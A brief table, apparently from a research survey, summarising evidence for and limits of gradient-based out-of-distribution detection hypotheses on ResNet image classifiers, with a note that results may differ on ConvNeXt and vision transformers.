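| OOD inputs have larger parameter gradients | Lee and colleagues found this on an MNIST ResNet-18 with an all-ones label | The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and a uniform target reversed the direction on ImageNet |
| OOD gradients leave the usual ID directions | Wu and colleagues found much larger projection losses for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18 | OOD gradients that stay within the ID directions go undetected |
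| OOD gradients have an unusual pattern | Chen and colleagues found fewer zero derivatives for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-34 | GAIA-Z's AUROC was 64.0% on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network |
| The loss has higher curvature on OOD data | Park and colleagues found this on average for ResNets trained on four datasets | The logit and feature curvatures are close to zero for confident OOD inputs |

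All four measurements come from ResNets. GradNorm's worst failures in later tests were on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, where the gradients could behave differently.
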